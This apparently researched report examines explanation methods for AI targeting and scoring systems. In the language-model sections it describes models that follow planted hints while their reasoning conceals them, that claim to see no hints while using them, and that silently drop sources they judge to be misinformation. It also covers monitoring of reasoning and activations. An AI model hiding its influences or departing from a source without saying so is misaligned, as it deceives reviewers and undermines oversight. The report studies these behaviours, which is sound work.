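The two models give the same result for every person, so no accuracy test on existing cases could tell them apart. Both explanations correctly describe their models' formulas, but a reviewer who sees credit for both *a* and *b* may mistake one call log for two pieces of evidence that corroborate each other.

To get these figures, SHAP has to calculate the score for *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, a combination that never occurs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such impossible combinations can make attributions misleading when inputs are highly correlated. Another version of SHAP accounts for the correlation. Because each input can be inferred from the other, either one is enough to determine the score, and each receives 2 under both models. This avoids the impossible combination but attributes part of the score to *b* even in the model that never uses it.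 The difference between the models would matter if someone corrected one database and not the other. If *b* dropped to 0 while *a* stayed at 3, the first model would still give 6 and the second would give 3.

Inputs in real data are rarely identical, but they are often so closely correlated that chance determines which one a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines rankings of how important inputs are to a model overall. Its computer-checked proof shows that, when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same when developers retrain the model, and put every pair of inputs in order. Retraining can produce equally good models that differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on more, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77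 public datasets.

Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and produces a tie when nothing separates the inputs. "Contact with a known member" and "high network score" would then appear as equals, a useful warning that the data give no basis for ranking one above the other. However, the average describes a group of models, while the score on the screen comes from one of them, and a tie would be wrong if that model computes 2*a*.

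### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, its attributions cannot generally be used to infer safely how the score would change if an input changed. A reviewer who sees that the calls added two points will naturally assume that fewer calls would have meant a lower score, but the attribution does not establish this. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between this score and the background average. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

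In a model with a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the background average. If the score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the attribution is +0.1 whether the score is rising, falling or flat at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs by showing that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, there is a flexible enough model that has both.

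They state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score is insensitive to an input or sensitive to it. The test's specificity is the chance that it correctly reports "insensitive", and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly reports "sensitive", each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

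The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the background includes cases some distance from the one being explained, and that the model's slope can change sharply in between. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition but linear models do not, so anyone who knew the formulas were linear could read the attributions for 2*a* and *a* + *b* correctly.

A worst case is weak evidence about typical models, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test cases. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On basic tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient could do better. On images, every method was comparable to guessing, but those tests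 concerned single pixels, which no reviewer would ask about.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a way around their proof, which is to state the exact question, change the input and run the model again, as the radar researchers did when they hid the ground. An approval screen could let the reviewer set the number of calls to three and see the new score. This takes a few seconds and access to the model, and the reviewer has to know which change to try.

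### Counterfactuals and similar training examples

A counterfactual explanation automates that search. It finds the smallest change to the input that would reverse the output:

minimise the distance between *x* and *x′*, provided that the model gives *x′* a different label from *x*.

Rudin's example is a bank that tells an applicant, "if you had $1000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan." For an image, software generates a slightly altered picture that receives a different label. If the label "missile transporter" disappeared when the software replaced the wall with a hedge and changed nothing else, the reviewer would have good evidence that the wall had affected the label.

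Which change is smallest depends on how the designers compare unlike things, such as one fewer phone call and one fewer trip near a base. Several changes may be equally small, and the screen may show only one. The change may also be impossible. Suppose the two models with inputs *a* and *b* flag anyone who scores 4 or more. Under *a* + *b*, lowering *b* from 3 to just below 1 while *a* stays at 3 would clear the man, but nobody can have those two values while both databases copy the same log. Under 2*a*, no change to *b* would clear him.

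The counterfactual "two fewer calls and he would not have been flagged" describes only the model's cutoff for flagging someone, but a reviewer might also take it as a statement about the man. Rudin adds that people making serious decisions often know something that is not in the database. If an analyst has learned that the man repairs phones for a living, the counterfactual does not show how far that should lower the score.

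Other methods explain an output by tracing it to the training data. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a particular prediction. The screen could show the image of the yard beside the ten examples that most influenced its label. An analyst might notice that every missile transporter among them stood in a walled compound, or that one of the examples had the wrong label.

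In the 2022 tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that when the model relied on a planted cue, whether the blur, the tag or the stripes, images with that cue became more common among the top-ranked examples. Detecting the cue this way still required someone who knew about it and chose a test image that contained it. The researchers also warned that the ranking could create false confidence, because top examples from the correct category look reassuring even when they rank highly for the wrong reason. The software will return ten examples even if nothing in the training data resembles the truck, so the screen should also show how similar each one is to it.

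### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which 10% it gets wrong.

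An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and the approximation used race. Rudin argues that this did not show that COMPAS itself used race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same pattern.

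Rudin's alternative to COMPAS uses three rules to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

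A short list of rules also shows what the model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If an army's scoring system had only five rules, an officer from the district could see that none mentioned a person's job. A readable rule can still be bad, such as one that counts changed phone numbers against people in a war zone.

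Critics reply that simple models may be less accurate. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) answers that many different models often predict equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". This tends to happen when outcomes are noisy, as they are when people predict behaviour from records. If many good models exist, some are likely to be simple. Rudin grants that this need not hold when the input determines the answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair, and that very complex networks dominate such tasks.

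The argument is therefore much better suited to scoring people than to labelling trucks. Even for people, nobody outside the armed forces can say whether a short list of rules would match the systems in use. Testing that would require reliable data on outcomes, which courts have in arrest records but armies often lack. The lack of such data also makes it hard for a supplier to prove that an opaque system is more accurate, so it isn't a good reason to prefer one.

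Images add a further difficulty because nobody can read a rule about thousands of pixels. Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve this by first predicting named features, such as "curved beak", and then choosing the label from those. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined such models in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They first trained classifiers only on the features that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species about 37% of the time, whereas widely used concept models score above 70%. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap suggested that the concept models were using information beyond the named features.

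Much of the accuracy recovered from a network's feature scores came from parts of the picture other than the features being scored. When researchers limited the network to small patches of the image, that accuracy fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network used the bird's head to score features of the body, wings and tail. In another common design, covering a body part barely changed the scores for its features. A military model built this way could display "launch rail: present" because of the shape of the cab, even if a tarpaulin hid the place where the rail would be.

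*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that this extra information does not make such models useless, because no list of features is complete, experts also give partial explanations, and a partial explanation has some value. This argument is reasonable if the user knows the explanation is partial. But an analyst who reads "launch rail: present" will probably assume that the model detected a launch rail.

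Models can also compare parts of an image with stored examples, or prototypes, so that the reviewer sees what the software matched. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, cautions that prototypes remain lists of numbers unless designers connect them to something people can view. They can also represent text markers and image edges instead of signs of disease.

### Which questions an explanation can answer

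The table compares the five families on the questions that a reviewer of the yard, or of a person's score, would need to ask.

| Reviewer's question | Saliency map | Shapley value | Counterfactual | Similar training examples | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What moved this score? | Roughly where, if the method passes tests | Yes, relative to a chosen background | In part | Which examples, but not which features | Yes, if the inputs are readable too |
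| What would change it? | Very small changes only, with a gradient map | Not reliably | Yes, for the change shown | No | Yes, by applying the rules again |
| Is this case unlike the training data? | No | No | No | A hint, if the screen shows how close they are | Only with a record of the training data |
| Was the label right? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is the source current? | No | No | No | No | No |
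| What was never collected? | No | No | No | No | No |

The last three rows follow from the information the methods use. Bilodeau and colleagues define a feature attribution method as a calculation from the model, the background data and the case. A counterfactual also comes from the model and the case, similar examples add the training data, and a readable model is its own explanation. Two towns could produce exactly the same image and the same nine-year-old database entry, even though the trucks in one carry missiles and the trucks in the other carry irrigation pipe. Each method's inputs would be identical, so it would give the same explanation for both towns, and that explanation could not show in which town the label is right.

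The same reasoning applies to the other two questions. The army might still own one yard and have sold the other, while the file has the same entry for both. A family might have moved into one shed without any sensor recording them, while the other shed is empty. A more faithful explanation would not reveal these differences, because they are not in the data.

An explanation can still lead a reviewer to ask for missing information. A reviewer who sees the tarpaulins highlighted on a map might request new pictures, and one who sees the database entry in a list of rules might ask when anyone last checked it.

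## Tests of language models' citations and stated reasons

A language model wrote the paragraph at the bottom of the yard's approval screen. It might read: "The vehicles are probably missile transporters, because imagery and database records agree." Unlike a saliency map, which may be flawed but is at least calculated from the model it describes, this sentence is only more output. The model could have produced it whether or not the agreement between imagery and records affected the conclusion.

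The paragraph is also selective. Suppose the software retrieved 40 documents about the yard and the paragraph mentions four. That selection depends on an assumption about what matters to the commander, which the screen doesn't show. One of the 36 omitted documents might be a land registry extract that names the farm cooperative.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Most tests of stated reasons examine this text, which someone reading only the final paragraph never sees.

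### Planted hints

Researchers can't observe directly why a model chose an answer, so they supply a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint.

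Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues to their prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail did not indicate that an explanation was complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

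These models were trained to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models without that training did worse.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it depended little on a model's size but a great deal on the type of hint.

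| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models disclosed using a hint more often when doing so looked like cheating than when it looked like ordinary deference. The hints in a target file are mostly of the second kind, such as analysts' opinions and earlier assessments. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The nine-year-old entry "vehicle depot, military" would probably resemble a helpful hint to a model summarising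 the file on the yard.

The percentages depend a lot on what counts as an acknowledgement. A looser method that started with a keyword search counted 97.3% of the professor hints as acknowledged, compared with the judge's 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor but justify the answer on other grounds. Similarly, the paragraph about the yard could mention the database entry in passing but present the imagery as decisive. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, probably because Young used more explicit hints, a broader definition and perhaps an updated version of the model. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more informative than any single rate.

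### What reaches the final text

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The test does not quite establish that, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and there is little reason to list influences in a short answer. But whatever the cause, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

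A force could also let reviewers read the model's reasoning, which would help an analyst who has an hour to spare. In Young's tests, the median length of that reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The highest median is nearly 3,000 English words, which take more than ten minutes to read, and a reviewer who reads all of it still can't tell what is missing from it.

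### Harder hints and newer models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each one 60 graduate-level science questions that it got right at least half the time. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. Since models sometimes choose a wrong option without any hint, the researchers subtracted that rate:

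undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the hint without acknowledging it − share that choose the same option with no hint.

With simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5 (about 23 of its 60 questions). With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always disclosed them.

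The explanation is that a model can copy an answer from a tag without writing anything down, but often needs to write out a calculation to complete it. The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that models are less likely to follow a hint when they have to reason about it.

This is reassuring about some dangers. A model working out an elaborate deception would probably have to write part of it down, where a monitor could find it. It is much less reassuring about the yard, because a model can repeat an old label without calculating anything. The simple-hint results are the relevant ones for most of the errors a reviewer needs to catch, such as an outdated entry or an analyst's guess treated as fact.

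Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. In the tests by Dhoot and colleagues, written steps greatly improved most models' multiplication of large numbers but raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually explained in writing how they had solved a complex hint, even when they could have solved it without writing. They suspect that training has made this a habit and warn that further training could remove it.

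They also tested when concealment begins, using four published versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages of its training. The version trained on worked examples followed hints most often and disclosed them most openly. After the next stage, which trained the model to favour one answer over another in each of a set of pairs, it followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, though, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present this as its own finding. Although the result comes from a single model family, it gives military buyers a reason to measure disclosure separately from resistance to hints, and to measure it again after each round of training.

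### Cues in retrieved documents

In these experiments the hint came with the question. With a targeting assistant, it would more often appear in a document that the software had retrieved. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models to see whether it matters where the hint appears.

Each scenario posed a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included a clue to the user's preference. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. Some clues plainly summarized the preference, while others were raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers counted the model's reasoning as open only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference.

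All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, and less often when it came as raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points to 77. Gema and colleagues combine the two rates that matter to an overseer:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records it).

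Suppose a model follows a preference in half of all cases, whether the clue to that preference is in the message or retrieved. If it discloses this influence 80% of the time when the clue is in the message but 30% of the time when the clue is retrieved, the undisclosed influence affects 10% of cases with message clues and 35% of cases with retrieved ones.

Instructions helped only a little. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15, and in one model family this happened mainly because disclosure got worse for clues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. Two other language models also read the transcripts to look for signs of influence. They did worse in the conditions where undisclosed influence was more common, so a second model would be least useful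 as a checker in those conditions.

Suppose the commander's earlier emails had called the site "the missile yard". An assistant with access to those emails might write a summary that favoured the same view without recording why, and the commander would then mistake their own repeated opinion for independent support. The experiment concerned political and ethical preferences. Its results could plausibly extend to beliefs about a building, but it did not test this.

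None of these experiments used targeting software or intelligence files. Most used examination questions with known answers, whereas the right answer about a target may never be known. A supplier might also have adapted its model to cite sources more carefully than the public versions do. The tests show that undisclosed influence is common in models of this general type, but they don't measure how often it occurs in any military system, including Maven, where the role of language models is disputed.

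### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. The model might use the hint and also work through other reasons for its answer. Its explanation would then be incomplete, but the reasons it gives could still be real.

Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, that half did not determine it. The effect varied considerably between tasks, so passing the test on one kind of question is weak evidence that a model would pass it on another.

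An incomplete account can be as dangerous as a false one for someone deciding whether to approve a strike. A summary could give three reasons that did influence the conclusion and omit a fourth, the old database entry. The summary might pass a test like Lanham's, but the commander would still have no reason to ask how old the entry was.

### Citations, omissions and lost caveats

Citations seem to solve the problem, because readers can check them without knowing anything about the model. To test them, a person reads every passage that a summary cites and checks whether it supports all of the sentence it is attached to. This gives two rates: the share of sentences that are fully supported, and the share of citations that give their sentence any support.

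In such a test, a checker can easily overlook a difference in certainty between a claim and its source. Suppose the imagery analyst had written "possible missile transporter, load covered", and the summary cites this note for the sentence "Imagery identified missile transporters." A hurried checker would accept the citation because the note is about the right trucks on the right night and mentions a missile transporter. But the summary has left out the analyst's doubt and the covered load that caused it.

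Omissions don't affect either rate. If a summary leaves out the land registry extract, the one document that would have stopped the strike, every sentence in the summary can still be fully supported, and the supplier could report a perfect citation score. To measure omissions, testers have to start with the source documents, decide which facts a reader would need and count how many appear in the summary.

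A model may also depart from a source because the content looks wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models' reasoning when they had to stay faithful to a document but produced something else. On documents it classes as "opposing sources", 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the output departed from it. On safety and social subjects, the share was 97%. GPT-4o's most common failure was to reason about how the document was organised without mentioning the departure. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful most often, with 81% of its reasoning texts classed as faithful. These are older models, and these proportions may have changed since.

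Distrust of a source is sometimes justified, especially in war. If the enemy's agriculture ministry announced that the yard now belonged to a farm cooperative, an experienced analyst would also be suspicious, but would normally report both the claim and the suspicion, and the commander could send a drone to look. A model that treated the announcement as propaganda and left it out would be deciding for both the analyst and the commander that the claim should be disregarded. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* points out that someone monitoring Claude's reasoning would see text that looked responsible, and would need the original instruction to recognise that the model had substituted a different task.

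### Reading a model's internal activity

If the written reasoning is incomplete, developers can look at the calculation itself. While a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the model has read and what it is about to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate these numbers into words and back. The first copy turns an activation *h* into a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training reduces the average error

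‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

so a description earns a better score if it carries more of the information in the original numbers. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has exposed assumptions that nobody had planned. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies left in other languages. In other cases, the descriptions revealed activations indicating that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although its reasoning did not mention this.

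The researchers tested whether the descriptions related to something real by editing one. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then wrote about a mouse or a house in roughly half of the attempts, which is good evidence of a causal link, though a loose one.

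The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims which recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. This is good enough for an engineer looking for leads. In the yard example, though, nobody doubts that the theme is military vehicles. A reviewer would want to know which document the model relied on and what year it was from, and the method is weakest on such details.

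Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A Google DeepMind team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring describes many of the available techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

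### Who can make which check

Even without access to the model, a reviewer can open the cited source and compare its wording and date with the summary, which is the most useful check. Asking the software for evidence against the conclusion may also turn up a document that the summary left out, though the reviewer has to open that document too. Asking the model whether it relied on an old entry is a poor substitute for these checks, because models have often failed to acknowledge what influenced them.

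If the software allows it, an analyst can also remove the old entry and generate the summary again. This is a planted-hint test in reverse. It needs several runs because the same model can produce different text each time. Suppose the summary mentions missile transporters in nine out of ten runs with the entry and three out of ten without it. If the analyst ran each version once, the mention would appear with the entry and not without it only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7).

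| Question about the summary | What a reviewer can do | What only a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited passage support the sentence? | Open it and compare the wording | Measure the failure rate over many files |
| Is the source current? | Compare its date with that of the latest images | Make the software show dates beside every claim |
| What did the summary leave out? | Search the files directly and ask for contrary evidence | Plant contrary documents and count how many reach the summary |
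| Did an unmentioned document decide the conclusion? | Generate the summary again without it, if possible | Run hint tests and examine activations |
| Did training make the model less open? | Nothing | Compare versions from different stages of training |

Developers should run their checks before deployment and after every update, as with the background tests for recognition models, while reviewers have to finish theirs before a decision is due. If a paragraph has eight citations, one of them unsound, and the commander has time to open two at random, the chance of finding the unsound one is one in four. If the source's date and original wording appeared beside each sentence, the commander could use them to choose which two to open.

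## Experiments on displays: showing operators reliability, uncertainty and reasoning

A date beside each sentence of a summary helps only if the commander notices it and acts on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, test this kind of question by giving operators different versions of a display and counting their mistakes. Much of their military work concerns combat identification, in which a soldier must decide whether a figure is a friend, an enemy or a civilian before shooting. A targeting officer may have much longer to decide than the soldier, who has seconds, but both must judge how far to trust a machine.

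### What "unknown" should mean

One type of aid sends a coded signal from a soldier's rifle to the transponders that friendly soldiers wear. It reports "friend" if a transponder answers and "unknown" if none does. An "unknown" may therefore be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

Suppose that everyone in view is a friend or an enemy, and that an enemy never triggers the "friend" signal. Let *f* be the share of friends and *m* the share of friends whose transponders fail. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

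P(enemy, given "unknown") = (1 − *f*) ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* × *m*].

The table applies this to 200 people. The last row adds civilians, who always count as "unknown".

| People in view | Transponders that fail | "Unknown" responses | Share who are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 friends, 100 enemies | 50% | 150 | 67% |
| 100 friends, 100 enemies | 25% | 125 | 80% |
| 180 friends, 20 enemies | 25% | 65 | 31% |
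| 80 friends, 80 civilians, 40 enemies | 25% | 140 | 29% |

A soldier who has learned from the second row that "unknown" usually means "enemy" would be wrong most of the time in the third and fourth rows, even though the equipment is the same and works equally well.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, found that people's readiness to shoot followed an identification aid's reliability more closely when they knew how reliable it was. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put reliability information on the display itself. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the right figure because they decide how many enemies appear and how often the aid fails. An army would have to estimate both, and its estimates could be out of date by the time a unit reached the next village.

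A single probability also hides how much evidence supports it. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated estimates should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to their users. The transferable belief model lets software assign some of its belief to "either" instead of dividing it all between "friend" and "enemy". For a contact that sensors have barely detected, the software might assign 0.1 to friend, 0.1 to enemy and 0.8 to either. For a contact with strong but conflicting reports, it might assign 0.5 to friend and 0.5 to enemy. A single probability would give both contacts a 50% chance of being an enemy, but a commander would want more surveillance of the first and to know which report about the second was wrong.

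### A confidence figure for each case

A reviewer can't tell from an overall reliability figure which outputs to doubt. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) points out that people have to adjust their reliance on a system when its performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources. A confidence figure for each case might help them do so.

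Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave such figures to 41 students. The students saw each simulated radar image for one second. After it disappeared, an aid reported a target with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and the student decided whether there was one. The researchers made the figures perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 25% of the images given 25% confidence contained a target. The table shows how often students reported a target, first in all images and then in images that contained none.

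| Aid's confidence | Clear images: all | Clear images: no target | Poor images: all | Poor images: no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 40% | 41% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 80% | 81% |

With clear images, students reported a target less often when there was none, so they were learning something from the image. With poor images, they reported a target about as often whether or not one was there, and their answers followed the aid's number.

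That is understandable, since someone who can't make out an image has little else to go on, but they are then no longer checking the aid. If an overconfident program had given a 75% chance of a target for images where the true chance was 25%, these students would probably have reported targets in most of them, at least at first. They might eventually have noticed the problem because, unlike many reviewers of air strikes, they learned after every answer whether they had been right.

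The aid's reputation also affected how often students reported a target. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as a highly advanced system with superior test scores, and to others as obsolete. On poor images marked 50%, the first group reported a target in an average of 15.7 out of 24 images and the second in 12.8. The description made no significant difference on clear images.

Soldiers in a more realistic experiment also relied on the machine when they could not see well. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) put 36 active-duty US soldiers in a virtual street and analysed the results of 29. A figure walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. In one condition, software only drew a box around the figure. In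 the others, it also showed an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate improved as the figure came closer.

Gardony and colleagues expected the estimates to make the soldiers more accurate, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. But the displays seemed to affect decisions about distant figures in unmistakable camouflage. About 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong with the box alone, compared to 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. These figures are rough because the study had so few soldiers.

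The soldiers were reluctant to call a distant figure an enemy when they had no estimate, a habit that Gardony and colleagues attribute to military training. That reluctance disappeared when they had the estimate. They answered after 3.3 seconds on average, before the estimate had much time to improve. A display designed to convey uncertainty may therefore have weakened a useful form of caution.

Pilots benefited more from confidence figures. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network aid for detecting and responding to ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated figures for its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's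 accuracy more precisely.

They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work. This part of the benefit would be hard to reproduce in targeting. A pilot who misjudges the ice can feel the aircraft behaving badly and try something else, but a commander can't reverse a strike after the bomb has landed. Showing updated confidence would be more useful earlier, when an analyst can still ask for another drone pass.

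### Warnings about errors and old data

A force could also tell reviewers how a system tends to fail. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies that tried this with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

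The yard's imagery analyst might attach a warning to the file that the model often mistakes pipe for missiles. This could lead the commander to check the load, but Dzindolet and colleagues' results suggest it could also reassure the commander that somebody understood the problem and had it under control. A warning that named a check, such as comparing the load's length with the missile's, might avoid this, but their studies did not compare the two kinds of warning.

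*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) is the study most relevant to the old database entry, though it concerned data only ten seconds old. Volunteers guarded a simulated checkpoint where friendly and enemy soldiers, who differed in uniform, weapons and way of walking, appeared one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 24 people did the task with no aid, with a rifle light that turned blue for friends, and with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots. Both aids helped them shoot more enemies and fewer friends, and neither was clearly better.

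In the second experiment, another 24 people used only the map, in four rounds. The map was live in the first and last rounds. It lagged by ten seconds in the second and third, and the researchers told the volunteers about the lag only in the third. The volunteers shot more than 90% of the enemies in every round, but they shot significantly more friends in both rounds with the lag, and telling them about it made no measurable difference.

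Such experiments separate a person's ability to tell friend from enemy from their general readiness to shoot. If *H* is the share of enemies they shoot and *F* the share of friends, then

ability = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and readiness = ½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95% and −1.64 for 5%. Someone who shoots 95% of enemies and 5% of friends has an ability of 3.29 and a readiness of 0. If they begin to shoot 20% of friends, their ability falls to 2.49 and their readiness rises to 0.40. In Bryant and Smith's experiment, readiness rose clearly with the delay, while any loss of ability was too small or too variable to detect.

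The likely reason is that volunteers treated a missing blue dot as a sign of an enemy. When a friend walked into view, the friend's dot was still elsewhere on the map. Volunteers were warned that every dot was late, but they were not told where the friends were now.

The study has some weaknesses. The warned round always came after the unwarned one, so people may have kept the habits they had just formed. The instructions also stressed the need to stop enemies from attacking an orphanage, because people in earlier trials had been too cautious. Still, friends were safer again once the map was live, so tiredness does not explain the errors.

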